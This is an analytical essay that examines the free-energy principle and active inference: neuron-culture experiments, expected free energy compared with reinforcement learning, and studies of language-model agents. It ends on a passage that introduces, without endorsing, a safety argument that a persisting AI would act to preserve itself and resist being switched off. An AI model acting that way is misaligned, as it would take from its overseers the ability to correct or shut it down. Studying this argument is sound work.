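Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a practical version of this objection in a 2023 blog post, *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. He considers a thermostat that switches on a heater when a room gets cold. We can say the system "predicts" a constant temperature and makes its prediction come true, or we can call it a feedback controller. Byrnes asks what happens if the thermostat sticks, if the heater can turn on only once an hour, or if two thermostats share one heater. He bets that people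 who think about feedback will find these questions easy.

Suppose two thermostats control one heater, one set to 18 °C and the other to 20 °C. If the heater runs only when the temperature is below both settings, a room in winter will stay near 18 °C. If either thermostat can turn it on, the room will stay near 20 °C. In the steady-state version of Friston's theory, the preferred temperature is the long-run average, so we have to work out what the heater does before we know what the system "predicts".

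Byrnes also doubts that it helps to combine perception and action in one framework. When the brain wrongly predicts what it will sense, the actual input shows what the right prediction would have been, but when an action fails, nothing shows which action would have been right. He concludes that the brain needs different algorithms for the two tasks, even if one equation covers both.

Roman Leventov answers Byrnes point by point in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*. He agrees that the algorithms can be separate, but says we should also study how they behave together, because they work inside a single brain. He thinks control theory suits machines that people design in detail, but gives a very incomplete picture of brains and neural networks, which grow or learn. He values the principle as a general language for discussing agents, including future AI systems whose design nobody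 yet knows.

A common language is useful, but it doesn't establish which claims about those systems are true. Leventov himself finds the usual step from the principle to active inference unconvincing. The principle concerns beliefs about what is happening now, while an agent that plans also needs beliefs about the future. He prefers to treat active inference as a theory "merely inspired by" the principle. If he is right, evidence for active inference doesn't automatically support the principle.

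Other defenders compare the principle to Hamiltonian mechanics, which restates Newton's laws using a system's energy, positions and momenta. Hamiltonian mechanics also applies to an enormous range of systems, and physicists don't reject it for failing to explain why stars burn hydrogen. Byrnes accepts the comparison as a test of the principle's usefulness. Physicists would find Hamiltonian mechanics hard to avoid, because it comes up in quantum mechanics and in working out which quantities stay constant. But Byrnes has yet to see a claim about the brain's algorithms that is easier to discuss with the free-energy principle than without it.

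Another defence is that the principle is a definition. Its supporters want to define "thing" and "belief" precisely in physical terms, and precise definitions can expose hidden contradictions. Mathematicians assumed that any property defines a set until Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that don't contain themselves, which would contain itself only if it didn't. A physical definition of belief could be useful in the same way, but people would have to judge it by whether it draws the right distinctions. Byrnes, for example, would like a definition of "agent" that includes him but excludes rocks and flames.

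### Neurons that played Pong

Leventov replies to Byrnes's challenge by citing an experiment. Brett Kagan and colleagues grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connected them to a version of the video game Pong (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, 2022). Eight electrodes signalled the position of the ball, and activity elsewhere in the culture moved the paddle up or down.

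When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 100 hertz for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture received pulses at random places and times for four seconds. Kagan and colleagues used active inference to predict that the neurons would change their activity to avoid unpredictable input. In 20-minute sessions, rallies were longer on average after the first five minutes, though they stayed short. Control setups without neurons showed no such improvement, and cultures did best when they received the full feedback.

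This experiment tested an added hypothesis, that neurons reorganise to avoid unpredictable stimulation, and not the principle itself. If the cultures had never improved, they would still have had a boundary and a typical range of activity, and a supporter of the principle could have said that the cultures expected to miss.

The results support that hypothesis only partly, because the two kinds of feedback differed in more than predictability. The stimulation after a miss had twice the voltage and lasted 40 times as long as the stimulation after a hit. Neurons might simply keep changing until a strong disturbance stops. Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom had already trained cultures in 2001 by switching off stimulation when the neurons gave the desired response, and their method did not depend on Friston's theory. A better test would keep the number of pulses, the voltage and the duration the same,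 and deliver the pulses in a regular pattern after a hit and a random one after a miss.

The published dispute was mostly about terminology. In 2023, Fuat Balcı and colleagues objected in the journal *Neuron* to the claims that the cultures showed intelligence and sentience. Kagan and colleagues replied that they had defined "sentience" as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. By this definition, a culture can be sentient without feeling anything, which most readers would not expect from the title.

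### Cultures that separated two signals

Takuya Isomura and colleagues (2023) made more precise predictions in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*. They stimulated cultures of rat neurons through 32 electrodes, using two hidden signals that switched on and off independently. Half the electrodes followed the first signal three-quarters of the time and the second a quarter of the time. The other half did the reverse. Over 100 sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to the first signal and others mainly to the second, although no electrode carried either signal alone.

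The researchers fitted a model of the network to the first ten sessions and used it to predict how the connections would change in the remaining sessions. The predictions matched the later recordings, and the estimated free energy fell as the neurons learnt. Drugs that made the neurons more or less excitable disrupted the separation of the signals. In the model, such drugs change the network's prior beliefs about whether each signal is on.

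These predictions could have failed, which makes this stronger evidence than the Pong experiment. But Isomura and colleagues acknowledge that applying the principle to real neurons requires committing to a particular process theory, and their experiment tested that theory. Their model is a network with a form of Hebbian learning, and its equations also describe descent on variational free energy for one generative model. A neuroscientist could have used the same equations to make the same predictions without knowing about the free-energy principle. If the predictions had been wrong, the researchers could have changed the learning rule or the generative model and kept the principle.

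The experiment could still show whether thinking in terms of free energy helps researchers find good models. Other groups could fit rival learning rules to the same ten sessions and compare the rules' predictions for the remaining 90.

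## Does active inference build agents that differ from reinforcement learning?

An engineer can write a program that chooses its actions by active inference. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a programmer decides what earns a reward. Supporters of active inference say that their agents explore without an added incentive and don't need a separate reward. Both claims depend on expected free energy, the score an active inference agent uses to rank its plans.

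### Expected free energy

Variational free energy is calculated from an observation, and a plan hasn't produced any observations yet. The agent therefore averages over the outcomes it predicts. The usual formula is

G = average of −ln p*(o) − average of KL[q(s|o) ‖ q(s)].

Here o is an outcome the agent would observe, and s is the hidden state of the world. The preference distribution p* gives high probability to outcomes the designer wants, so the first average is low when a plan is likely to produce them. The agent's belief is q(s) before the outcome and q(s|o) after it. The second average is the expected information gain, or how much the agent expects its belief to change. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest G.

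Suppose someone asks a booking assistant for a flight to San José. The assistant assigns a 70 per cent probability to the city in California and 30 per cent to the one in Costa Rica. Its preference distribution gives the right ticket a probability of 0.95 and the wrong ticket 0.05, so their surprisals are 0.05 and 3.00 nats. If it books California at once, the average surprisal is 0.935 nats. The traveller's reaction will also reveal which city they meant, an information gain of 0.611 nats. Subtracting this gain from the average surprisal gives a G of 0.324 nats.

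If the assistant asks first, the information gain is again 0.611, but the ticket will be right, so its surprisal is only 0.051. G is then −0.560 plus the penalty for asking. The assistant should ask if that penalty is less than 0.88 nats.

The information gain is the same for both plans, so it doesn't affect this choice. The question is worth asking because it prevents wrong bookings, which is also why an agent that planned ahead to maximise reward would value it.

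Information gain affects the choice between plans when one plan reveals more than another. Suppose the assistant's model also includes whether the traveller prefers tea or coffee, with both equally likely, although the booking doesn't depend on it. The answer provides 0.69 nats of information, so the assistant would ask if the penalty for asking were smaller than that, whereas an agent that valued only the ticket would never ask.

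*Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, a preprint by Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), derives a rule for when each kind of agent should ask a question. An agent built to reduce its uncertainty should ask when the expected information gain exceeds the cost of the question. An agent built to avoid mistakes should ask when doing so would reduce its expected loss by more than that cost. At a cost of 0.7 nats, the first agent should not ask the question about San José, which has an expected information gain of only 0.611 nats, but the second should. The two rules coincide if the agent's task is to state its probabilities and the loss is the surprisal of the truth.

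### The case for active inference

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) sets out a programme for building AI with active inference. All 20 authors were affiliated with VERSES, a company that develops active inference software. They define intelligence as the capacity to gather evidence for a model of the world, and argue that "to be intelligent is (in part) to be curious".

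A reinforcement learning agent that gets no reward until it opens a locked door may never look for the key. Programmers often solve this by adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. An active inference agent chooses actions that minimize expected free energy, which already includes a term for information gain, so it has a reason to turn on the light in a dark room even if nothing in the room is valuable.

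The designer still controls how much curiosity counts, though less visibly, through the agent's preferences. If the preference for the right ticket rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the value of asking about the destination rises from 0.88 to 1.38 nats, while the value of asking about tea stays at 0.69. Sharper preferences make curiosity relatively less important, as a smaller curiosity bonus would.

De Vries also argues that an agent can use explicit probabilities to work out which action would reduce its uncertainty. An agent with only a single number for its surprise can't do this, because it knows that it is uncertain but not about what. He imagines a robot footballer that can't see the ball and moves to get a better view before it decides what to do. He accepts that some kinds of reinforcement learning also represent uncertainty and explore, but objects that engineers often add these abilities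 as separate parts. He offers no benchmark comparisons.

Supporters also prefer to express goals as a distribution over outcomes. De Vries argues that it is very hard to write a reward function that works in every situation a robot might meet, and that a standard reinforcement learning agent can't question whether its reward is correct. But someone has to choose the preference distribution too. Dutta and colleagues note that ln p*(o) can serve as a reward. The assistant's preferences are equivalent to a reward of −0.05 for the right ticket and −3.00 for the wrong one, and a designer could get these numbers wrong whether they are written as probabilities or as rewards. Reinforcement learning researchers have also built agents that treat the reward as unknown and infer it from what people do.

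De Vries makes a more practical argument about hardware. A robot based on reinforcement learning may combine an image-recognition network, a planner, a controller and a learning algorithm, each with its own software. He proposes replacing them all with one kind of calculation, in which small parts of a probabilistic model pass messages to one another. The robot could stop the calculation at any moment and act on its current beliefs, which would help when a decision can't wait or the battery is low. This advantage would come from message passing, which engineers already use to correct errors in digital communication, and an agent that maximised reward could also use it.

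### Control as inference

Reinforcement learning researchers had separately found a way to treat decisions as inference, called control-as-inference. They add an artificial variable that records whether the agent acted optimally, and make the probability that it did proportional to the exponential of the reward. They then calculate which actions are probable given that the agent acted optimally.

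In the San José example, this variable has probability 0.95 for a right booking and 0.05 for a wrong one. Booking California therefore has probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68 of being optimal, and booking Costa Rica has probability 0.32. If the two bookings were equally likely beforehand, the agent should choose California with probability 0.68.

Dutta and colleagues report that a 2020 comparison by Beren Millidge and his co-authors found that control-as-inference and active inference differ mainly in how they encode rewards or preferences. Control-as-inference keeps the model of the world neutral and puts the reward in the extra variable, while active inference builds preferences into the model, so the assistant "expects" to book the right ticket. Programmers can transfer algorithms between the two frameworks. When Millidge scaled up active inference with deep neural networks, the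 results were similar to those of deep reinforcement learning.

The translation also works in the other direction. Dutta and colleagues show that a reinforcement learning agent has essentially the same objective as an active inference agent if its reward is ln p*(o), plus a bonus for information gain, minus a penalty for observations that would be noisy even if the hidden state were known. They value active inference as a compact way to design agents that can choose what to find out before they act, and do not present it as a rival to reinforcement learning.

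### Where the information gain comes from

If the two frameworks are so close, the strongest remaining claim for active inference is that curiosity follows from its principles and doesn't have to be added separately. Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley disputed this in 2021 by showing that expected free energy is not the natural extension of variational free energy to future observations.

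An agent can expect to update its belief when a future observation arrives. If it updates correctly, its variational free energy will equal the surprisal. Its average free energy over future observations is then the average of −ln p*(o), which has no information-gain term. For the assistant, this average is 0.935 nats if it books at once and 0.051 nats plus the penalty for asking if it asks first.

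Kenny finds two approximations behind the usual formula. One treats the agent's belief after an observation as the same as its belief before. The other replaces the model's account of how observations relate to hidden states with the agent's own updated belief. If both held exactly, the observation would carry no information about the hidden state, so the information gain would be zero. In the San José example, the formula is derived by assuming that the traveller's answer leaves the odds at 70 to 30, yet it gives an information gain of 0.611 nats, as if the answer had changed them. Kenny calls this "clearly problematic" and adds that several surveys and tutorials adopt the formula without deriving it.

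The formula can still be a good way to choose actions. But if Millidge and Kenny are right, a designer who uses it has added a reward for information, much as a reinforcement learning researcher adds a bonus. The free-energy principle then gives no special reason to expect the resulting agent to do better.

### Matching a distribution

Millidge also asked which objectives do lead to curiosity. He distinguished agents that try to make their outcomes as probable as possible under the preference distribution from agents that try to match the whole distribution. Suppose an agent's preferences for lunch are 60 per cent soup and 40 per cent salad. It has soup every day if it maximises probability, but only three days out of five if it matches the distribution.

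The matching agent minimises

KL[q(o) ‖ p*(o)] = average of −ln p*(o) − entropy of q(o),

where q(o) is the distribution of outcomes it predicts. The entropy term rewards variety. This entropy equals the expected information gain plus the average noise in the observations, so the agent has a reason to seek outcomes that depend on something it doesn't yet know. But noise satisfies it too. It could choose lunch by tossing a coin and learn nothing about food. An agent that maximises utility also explores when information will help it later, as the San José example shows, but it doesn't value information for its own sake.

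Matching treats success above the preferred rate as a mismatch, which is odd when success is what matters. If the assistant books at once, its predicted success rate is 70 per cent and the preferred rate is 95 per cent, a divergence of 0.324 nats. If it asks first, its success rate is 100 per cent and the divergence is 0.051 nats. Because the agent is penalised for exceeding 95 per cent, asking first is worth only 0.27 nats, less than a third of its value under expected free energy.

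Kenny replaces expected free energy with a divergence of this general kind. His agent minimises the divergence of its beliefs about past and future events from its model. For observations it has already made, this divergence is the same as variational free energy, so the agent uses one quantity for both perception and action. A standard algorithm is guaranteed to lower the divergence at every step, but there is no such guarantee for expected free energy. Lowering the divergence tends to increase information gain but doesn't always.

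When derived without the two approximations, expected free energy differs from Kenny's criterion only by the entropy of the predicted observations. Kenny writes that only experiments can determine whether this extra term is useful.

Both approaches have the same difficulty with long plans. With four possible actions at each of ten steps, there are more than a million plans to compare. Kenny suggests a second model that generates sequences of actions, so that the search grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The agent's long-run behaviour then depends on this second model, which would have to learn the preferences from suitable training data, so the designer would choose the data instead of the distribution.

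### Ten games

The best-known benchmark result comes from AXIOM, an agent that researchers at VERSES introduced in 2025. AXIOM divides a video game's screen into objects, learns how each object moves and expands its model when something new happens. It chooses actions by their predicted reward and information gain. The researchers compared it with two reinforcement learning agents: DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and practises inside it, and BBF, which learns the value of each action directly.

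Each agent played ten simple games for 10,000 steps per game. AXIOM's average reward was higher than or about equal to its rivals', and its model was far smaller. This is good evidence that an agent can learn some games quickly without a large neural network.

AXIOM's result against DreamerV3 is weaker evidence for active inference. VERSES has a commercial interest in the result, and its researchers designed the games, in which a few simple shapes move and collide. AXIOM has a built-in assumption that the world consists of objects, which DreamerV3 has to learn from pixels. Because the agents differ in both their models and how they choose actions, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. AXIOM also receives a reward from the game, as its rivals do, so the comparison doesn't test whether goals work better as distributions than as rewards. The benchmark lasts only 10,000 steps,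 so it measures how fast agents learn rather than how well they could eventually play.

### Twenty questions

Dutta and colleagues studied exploration more directly with a version of Twenty Questions. A language model had to identify a hidden item from a table by asking about one listed attribute at a time. Some tables contained 25 or 100 animals, cars or places with yes-or-no attributes. Others contained 100, 200 or 300 abstract objects with eight attributes, such as colour and shape, each with up to five possible values.

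The answers were always truthful, so the researchers could calculate the remaining uncertainty exactly. With 25 places, it starts at log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits. In one example, the answer "no" to a model's question about whether the place is coastal leaves nine candidates, or 3.17 bits.

The researchers also calculated the best possible strategy. If C is the set of remaining candidates, the expected number of further questions is

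V(C) = minimum over questions of [1 + average V(candidates left after the answer)].

Seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, steadily narrowed down the candidates, but in both kinds of game they asked more questions than the best strategy requires. The models could not use tools, and a short program to store and filter the table would have made the task much easier. Newer models may also come closer to the best strategy.

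The study shows that these language models could have asked better questions, but not that active inference is the way to improve them. The formula for V is a case of Richard Bellman's dynamic programming, which also underlies much reinforcement learning. When the agent has no preference among answers, as in this game, minimizing expected free energy means asking whichever question brings the most information at the next step. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always the best question in the long run.

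In another, more practical task, GPT-4o wrote product descriptions for a user who wanted a particular tone, length and format but hadn't mentioned them. A version that could ask up to two questions met the requirements on nine of 24 test tasks, compared with one for a version that asked nothing. The version that could ask questions used about 219 tokens per task instead of 112.

This is a large improvement, but the researchers had set the weights by hand, ranking format first, length second and tone third. The program that checked the descriptions tested format and length but not tone. A fixed instruction to ask about format and then length would probably have worked just as well.

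In another trial, Dutta and colleagues used a score based on expected free energy to decide which of six system prompts to test next. They set the weight on information gain to start at 1 and fall steadily to 0.1. This weight closely resembles the adjustable bonus that active inference was supposed to make unnecessary.

### A free-energy reward for language models

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning*, use the principle to train language models on problems without supplying the correct answers. Their method is called FREIA. The model answers each problem eight times, and the reward for an answer is

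R = C × (1 if it is the most common answer, otherwise 0) + (1 − C) × tanh(−ln w).

Here w is the answer's share of the eight answers, after raising each count to a power α and scaling the results to add up to one. C measures agreement, from 0 if the answers are evenly divided to 1 if they are all the same. The formula therefore favours the majority answer when the model is consistent and rare answers when it isn't.

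Suppose six answers are "4" and two are "13". If α is 1, C is 0.19, and each "13" gets a reward of 0.72 while each "4" gets 0.42. If α is 2, each "4" gets more, 0.58 against 0.46. The researchers' choice of α can therefore determine which answer the training encourages, and the free-energy principle doesn't specify what α should be.

The link to active inference depends on two assumptions that Huang and colleagues state openly. They treat the most common answer as the preferred outcome and an answer's rarity as its information value. The second assumption differs greatly from expected free energy, because a rare answer may be a random error that gives the model no information.

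On six mathematics benchmarks, FREIA did slightly better on average than TTRL, an existing method that rewards only the majority answer. The average scores for three small models were 38.5 against 38.1, 30.1 against 29.5, and 45.9 against 45.4. The third model scored 40.6 before training, so majority voting alone accounts for 4.8 of the 5.3 points gained. FREIA also separately adjusts the training signal based on how lopsided the rewards are, so the remaining half a point isn't due only to the free-energy reward.

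Some of the differences depend on very few problems. With the second model, FREIA solved one more problem than TTRL on each of two 30-problem tests, which raised its average by 1.1 points, more than its entire lead of 0.6 points. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, so it is also unclear whether the method would help much larger ones.

### Choosing experts

The preprint *Affinity Is Not Enough* (Wong, 2026) applies the principle to a different part of a language model. Many large models contain separate subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A standard router uses only the representation of the current token. Wong adds a memory of earlier tokens, a weight for each expert's recent accuracy, and a prediction of what comes next.

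In a small test with four experts, the standard router gave the correct expert a probability of 0.006 just before the subject changed. Memory alone raised this to 0.301, prediction alone left it at 0.006, and the two together raised it to 0.748. Weighting by accuracy made no difference here, but it helped in another test where some experts were much less reliable than others.

Predicting a change of subject requires memory because the last token before the change looks like any other token on the old subject. The memory builds up while the subject stays the same, and the router learns that a high enough level means a change is due. This works like a clock, so it suits a test in which changes come on schedule. Ordinary text changes subject at irregular times, so the benefit there could be much smaller.

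Wong also trained a small language model that predicts text one character at a time. When the subject of the text changed, memory cut the model's error from 6.56 to 4.01 bits per character. Adding prediction improved the choice of expert but didn't reduce the error further.

Wong writes that these mechanisms are "inspired by — not strictly derived from" the free-energy principle. The memory is a simple recurrent network, and statisticians have long given more weight to measurements with smaller errors. Wong also cites two other groups that added memory to routers without deriving it from the principle. The principle may have helped him think of combining these parts, but an engineer could build and test the same router without it.

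### Separating the principle from its parts

To find out whether expected free energy itself improves an agent, researchers would have to change only the objective. They could give three copies of AXIOM the same model of objects and the same planner. One would maximise reward alone, one would maximise reward plus an adjustable bonus for information, and one would minimise expected free energy. The games should come from someone outside VERSES, and some should hide information that is hard to find.

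If the copy with the adjustable bonus did as well after a little tuning, the only possible advantage of expected free energy would be that engineers could skip the tuning. Even then, they would need to be able to choose the preference distribution without trying several versions first.

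## Do these theories predict how language models and AI agents behave?

Some researchers use active inference or the physics of driven systems to explain what today's leading language models do, and to predict what they will do when they can act. The companies that built these models, however, did not design them to minimise expected free energy.

### Prediction with weak feedback

A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text, which lowers the average surprisal of that text. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that this makes it an unusual kind of active inference agent. It has a generative model of its input, and its output serves as the active states in a Markov blanket, because text changes the world when people carry out the model's plans, other programs use its output, or its writing ends up on web pages.

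The language models of 2023 mostly lacked feedback from action to perception. An animal senses the effect of a movement almost at once, but a language model's text could affect its weights only when a company trained a new version, about once a year. Kulveit and colleagues expected this feedback loop to tighten as new models trained on published text from older ones, developers fine-tuned models on users' conversations, and models eventually learned continuously while people used them.

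They predicted that a tighter loop would make models more aware of themselves. They compared this to a person watching dozens of security camera feeds who waves a hand to find out which figure is them. They also predicted that models would learn to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them more like agents.

In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr, Friston and colleagues see a deeper difference between organisms and generative AI. An organism's model has to control the sensations its actions produce, so the organism constantly tests the model by acting. The researchers call generative AI passive and argue that such testing is essential to genuine understanding. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the difference may mostly disappear once the feedback loop between an AI's actions and its inputs tightens.

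### Agents that see what they have done

By 2026 the feedback loop has become tighter, though mainly by a route that Kulveit and colleagues considered minor. A coding agent edits a program, runs it, reads the error message and edits it again, all within seconds. The error message is added to the text the model is working on, but the model's weights usually stay the same until its developer trains it again.

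*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, 2026), a preprint from July, introduces a program that searches agent software for feedback paths that can repeat without limit while costs or stored data grow. The program scanned 6,549 repositories and flagged 74 possible faults, and a manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. Those projects make up less than 1 per cent of the repositories, though the scan may have missed other faults. An agent can evidently receive feedback on its actions and still need a programmer to tell it when to stop. The faults are in the software around the models, so the study doesn't measure how often a model would get stuck.

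"Passive" is therefore no longer a good description of these agents. When a test fails, the result contradicts what the agent expected of its own program, which is the kind of check Pezzulo and colleagues have in mind. Developers also train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning, so the models now learn partly by acting. They still have no body that they must keep alive. But if an agent can repair a fault nobody has seen before and still lack "genuine understanding", it is unclear what an agent without such understanding would be unable to do. Pezzulo and colleagues could make their claim testable by naming a task that no agent without a body can learn.

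The prediction that models will change the world to suit their predictions has less support. Suppose a chatbot can ask a customer either a yes-or-no question, whose answer has an average surprisal of 0.33 nats, or an open question, whose answer has 3 nats. An agent that acted to make its input predictable would ask the yes-or-no question. Ordinary training on a transcript makes the model better at predicting the answer to each question, but doesn't reward it for choosing the question whose answer is easier to predict. To do that, training would have to reward the choice based on the answer that followed, as reinforcement learning can. Developers who use reinforcement learning usually reward helpful answers or working code, which need not be predictable.

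Researchers could test the prediction by repeatedly training a model on its own conversations, using only the next-token objective. They could compare it with a copy trained on the same number of conversations from a fixed earlier version of the model. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the first model should increasingly steer users towards answers it can predict.

Kulveit and colleagues also use active inference to explain hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. A model's training text jumps between many speakers, periods and settings. A sentence about a drawn sword could come from a history book, a fantasy novel or a video game, so the model has to keep many possible worlds in play. The researchers suggest training on documents in a more systematic order. Others blame training and tests that reward guessing more than admitting ignorance. The two explanations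 imply different remedies, so testing each remedy separately could help decide between them.

### Words that add up to 100

Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, look for a physical law in how an agent moves from one answer to the next. They treat each answer as a state and propose that the steps between states satisfy detailed balance, as in a physical system at equilibrium:

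π(f) P(f → g) = π(g) P(g → f).

Here π(f) is the long-run share of time the agent spends in state f, and P(f → g) is the probability that its next state is g. When detailed balance holds, the agent goes from f to g as often as from g to f, so it can't keep circulating in one direction. Suppose the steps from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A each have a probability of 0.5, while each reverse step has a probability of 0.1. A trip around the loop is then 125 times as probable as the reverse trip, so detailed balance fails.

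Anyone who thinks of AI as a driven system would not expect this proposal, because Friston's nonequilibrium steady states and Prigogine's chemical oscillations both involve circulation. The proposal concerns only the statistics of the answers, not the chips that produce them, which are far from equilibrium and give off a lot of heat.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave each model a word whose letters add up to 100 (counting A as 1 and Z as 26), such as WIZARDS, and asked for another. Each model answered 20,000 times. GPT-5 nano produced 645 different valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced five. Claude kept returning to ATTITUDE. In a separate trial with 100 starting words, some of them nonsense such as TTTTT, 89 of Claude's chains and 99 of Gemini's reached ATTITUDE within ten steps.

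Claude's answers couldn't have contradicted the hypothesis. Leaving aside two words it never returned to, every step between different words went to or from ATTITUDE. These steps form a star with no loops, and detailed balance always holds without loops.

GPT-5 nano provides a real test. For 140 sets of three words, Song and colleagues measured the steps between every pair and found that the loops balanced within the margin of error. They also fitted a number V, called a potential, to each word. Under detailed balance,

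ln [P(f → g) / P(g → f)] = V(f) − V(g),

if the scale of V is chosen suitably. They then calculated the correlation between the two sides. They did the same for an agent that used several language models to propose formulas for a set of measurements, with 50,228 recorded steps among 7,484 formulas. As controls, they built agents whose states were random strings with no meaning.

| Task | Pairs of states | Correlation | With steps randomised | With balance imposed |
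|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting formulas, several models | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Letters add up to 100, GPT-5 nano | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S, Qwen2.5 | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Digits add up to 15, Qwen2.5 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Letter sum divisible by 10, Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Random strings, GPT-5 nano | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
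| Random strings, Qwen2.5 | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

Detailed balance is a good approximation for the formulas and a rougher one for GPT-5 nano's words. The correlation for the five-letter words is closer to the correlations for the meaningless strings than to the one for the formulas. The tasks with 15 and 7 pairs have too few to add much evidence.

The correlations also leave out most of the data, because they use only pairs of states with steps in both directions. GPT-5 nano made 8,805 of its 9,473 distinct steps in one direction only. Song and colleagues checked these one-way steps separately and found that they mostly fit the hypothesis, but many occurred only once.

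### What the fitted potential measures

Song and colleagues suggest that language models may have learned an underlying potential instead of general rules and strategies. They say this potential measures how far the model "perceives" a state to be from the goal.

A model with favourite answers and no goal would give the same result. Suppose it answers ATTITUDE 60 per cent of the time, DISCIPLINE 30 per cent and EXCELLENT 10 per cent, whatever word it receives. A trip around these three words has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 in either direction, so detailed balance holds exactly, and the potential of each word is its surprisal. Song and colleagues' own figures support this explanation. For GPT-5 nano, they found a correlation of 0.97 between the potential and the surprisal of each word's long-run frequency, after grouping similar values.

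In the formula task, the potential clearly differs from the goal of fitting the data. One formula is a × tanh(bx + c) + d, where the agent can adjust a, b, c and d. Setting c to zero gives a simpler formula, so the flexible formula can always fit the data at least as closely. Yet its potential is 5.70, while the simpler formula's is −1.57. These values imply the agent is about 1,400 times as likely to replace the flexible formula with the simpler one as to do the reverse. Song and colleagues accept that the states a model favours needn't perform better on real data.

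They also searched for a general rule that would calculate a formula's potential from its structure. The best rule had 49 adjustable parameters. The potential it calculated fell in 70 per cent of the more probable steps and rose in 26 per cent. The rule describes some of the models' behaviour, but it would be a more convincing prediction if it also worked for new measurements.

Song and colleagues propose that such potentials may carry over from one model to another. DISCIPLINE and ATTITUDE are the only words with measured potentials for both Claude and Gemini. DISCIPLINE's potential is 6.4 higher than ATTITUDE's for Claude but only 0.6 higher for Gemini. Under the theory, each model can have its own scale, so two words aren't enough to show whether the models share a potential.

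One of the theory's practical predictions is correct but doesn't depend on the physics. If an agent accepts an answer only when n of its attempts agree, differences in potential become about n times larger, because the chance that n independent attempts all give the same unlikely answer is roughly that answer's probability to the power of n. If one step is twice as likely as its reverse, requiring five matching answers makes it about 32 times as likely as its reverse, whether or not detailed balance holds.

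The potential also doesn't stop an agent from repeating itself. Song and colleagues write that it helps models avoid repetitive cycles, but Gemini got stuck alternating between ATTITUDE and DISCIPLINE, which detailed balance allows. They add that detailed balance may not hold when an agent makes many tool calls or interacts a lot with its surroundings. Their result therefore may not apply to the coding agents in Hou's survey.

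A better test for goals would be to change the goal and fit the potential again. For example, researchers could ask the same model for the rarest word it knows whose letters add up to 100. If common words such as ATTITUDE still had the lowest potential, the potential would reflect the model's habits more than its goal.

### A queue that feeds itself

In multi-agent systems, one agent's output often becomes another's input. In the preprint *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders*, Van Rooyen (2026) distinguishes the trained model from the loop of requests, answers and checks that runs on it. He classes the model as a machine because its weights remain when the power is off. The loop exists only while work flows through it, so he calls it a dissipative structure "in the informational sense".

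In his model, tasks wait in a queue for a worker to check them. If a task misses its deadline, the system uses the unchecked output anyway, and this creates α new tasks on average. Let ℓ be the work arriving from outside and x the total work, both as shares of the worker's capacity, and let θ be the deadline divided by the average time per task. Then

x = ℓ + αx e^(−(1 − x)θ).

The exponential is the share of tasks that miss their deadline. With α = 0.5 and θ = 5, outside work at 50 per cent of capacity produces a total load of 52 per cent, and outside work at 65 per cent produces a total of 78 per cent. If outside work rises slightly above 65 per cent, the equation has no solution with a stable queue, and the system jumps to a state in which every task misses its deadline. The extra tasks then double the workload, so the queue can shrink only if outside work falls below 50 per cent. If α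 is 1 or more, cutting outside work can't end the overload, and someone has to clear the queue or check more of the output.

The equation is only approximate. In van Rooyen's simulation of this case, the collapse came at about 50 per cent instead of the predicted 65, because new tasks tended to arrive when the queue was already long.

He also ran an experiment in which one worker program solved systems of linear equations under real deadlines. Given the measured task times, with α = 0.5 and θ = 8, the system should have collapsed at 80 per cent of capacity. In eight runs, it collapsed at between 69 and 80 per cent. When he reduced the load, the system recovered only at around 16 per cent, after working through a backlog of up to 18,000 tasks.

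This is good evidence that such queues can fail suddenly and recover slowly, but the experiment involved no language model, and van Rooyen programmed the feedback himself. He notes that the same mathematics applies to overloaded websites and call centres. He also accepts that heat plays no part in the collapse, and that the instability destroys the useful state, whereas in convection instability creates the pattern. An engineer could make the same predictions from queueing theory without the term "dissipative structure".

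Van Rooyen concludes that scaling isn't a safety strategy, because neither accuracy nor capacity appears in his condition for avoiding a sudden collapse. But extra capacity can make a collapse impossible. Suppose outside work takes up 70 per cent of capacity in the example with α = 0.5. Doubling the worker's speed would cut this to 35 per cent, well below the 50 per cent needed to sustain a collapsed state. A more accurate model would probably also create less rework, which would lower α.

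He proposes repeating the measurements on commercial agent systems, whose logs record which outputs lead to new tasks. Researchers could use logs from normal operation to calculate the load at which a system would collapse, then test whether it collapses at that load. If it did, they would have a useful prediction about AI systems, although not about any model's goals or understanding.

### Does persistence imply self-preservation?

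According to the free-energy principle, a self-organising system with a lasting boundary mostly stays in its expected states, a claim that *Active inference goes to school* repeats. One safety argument based on this claim is that an AI system that persists must also act to preserve itself, so it will resist being switched off.

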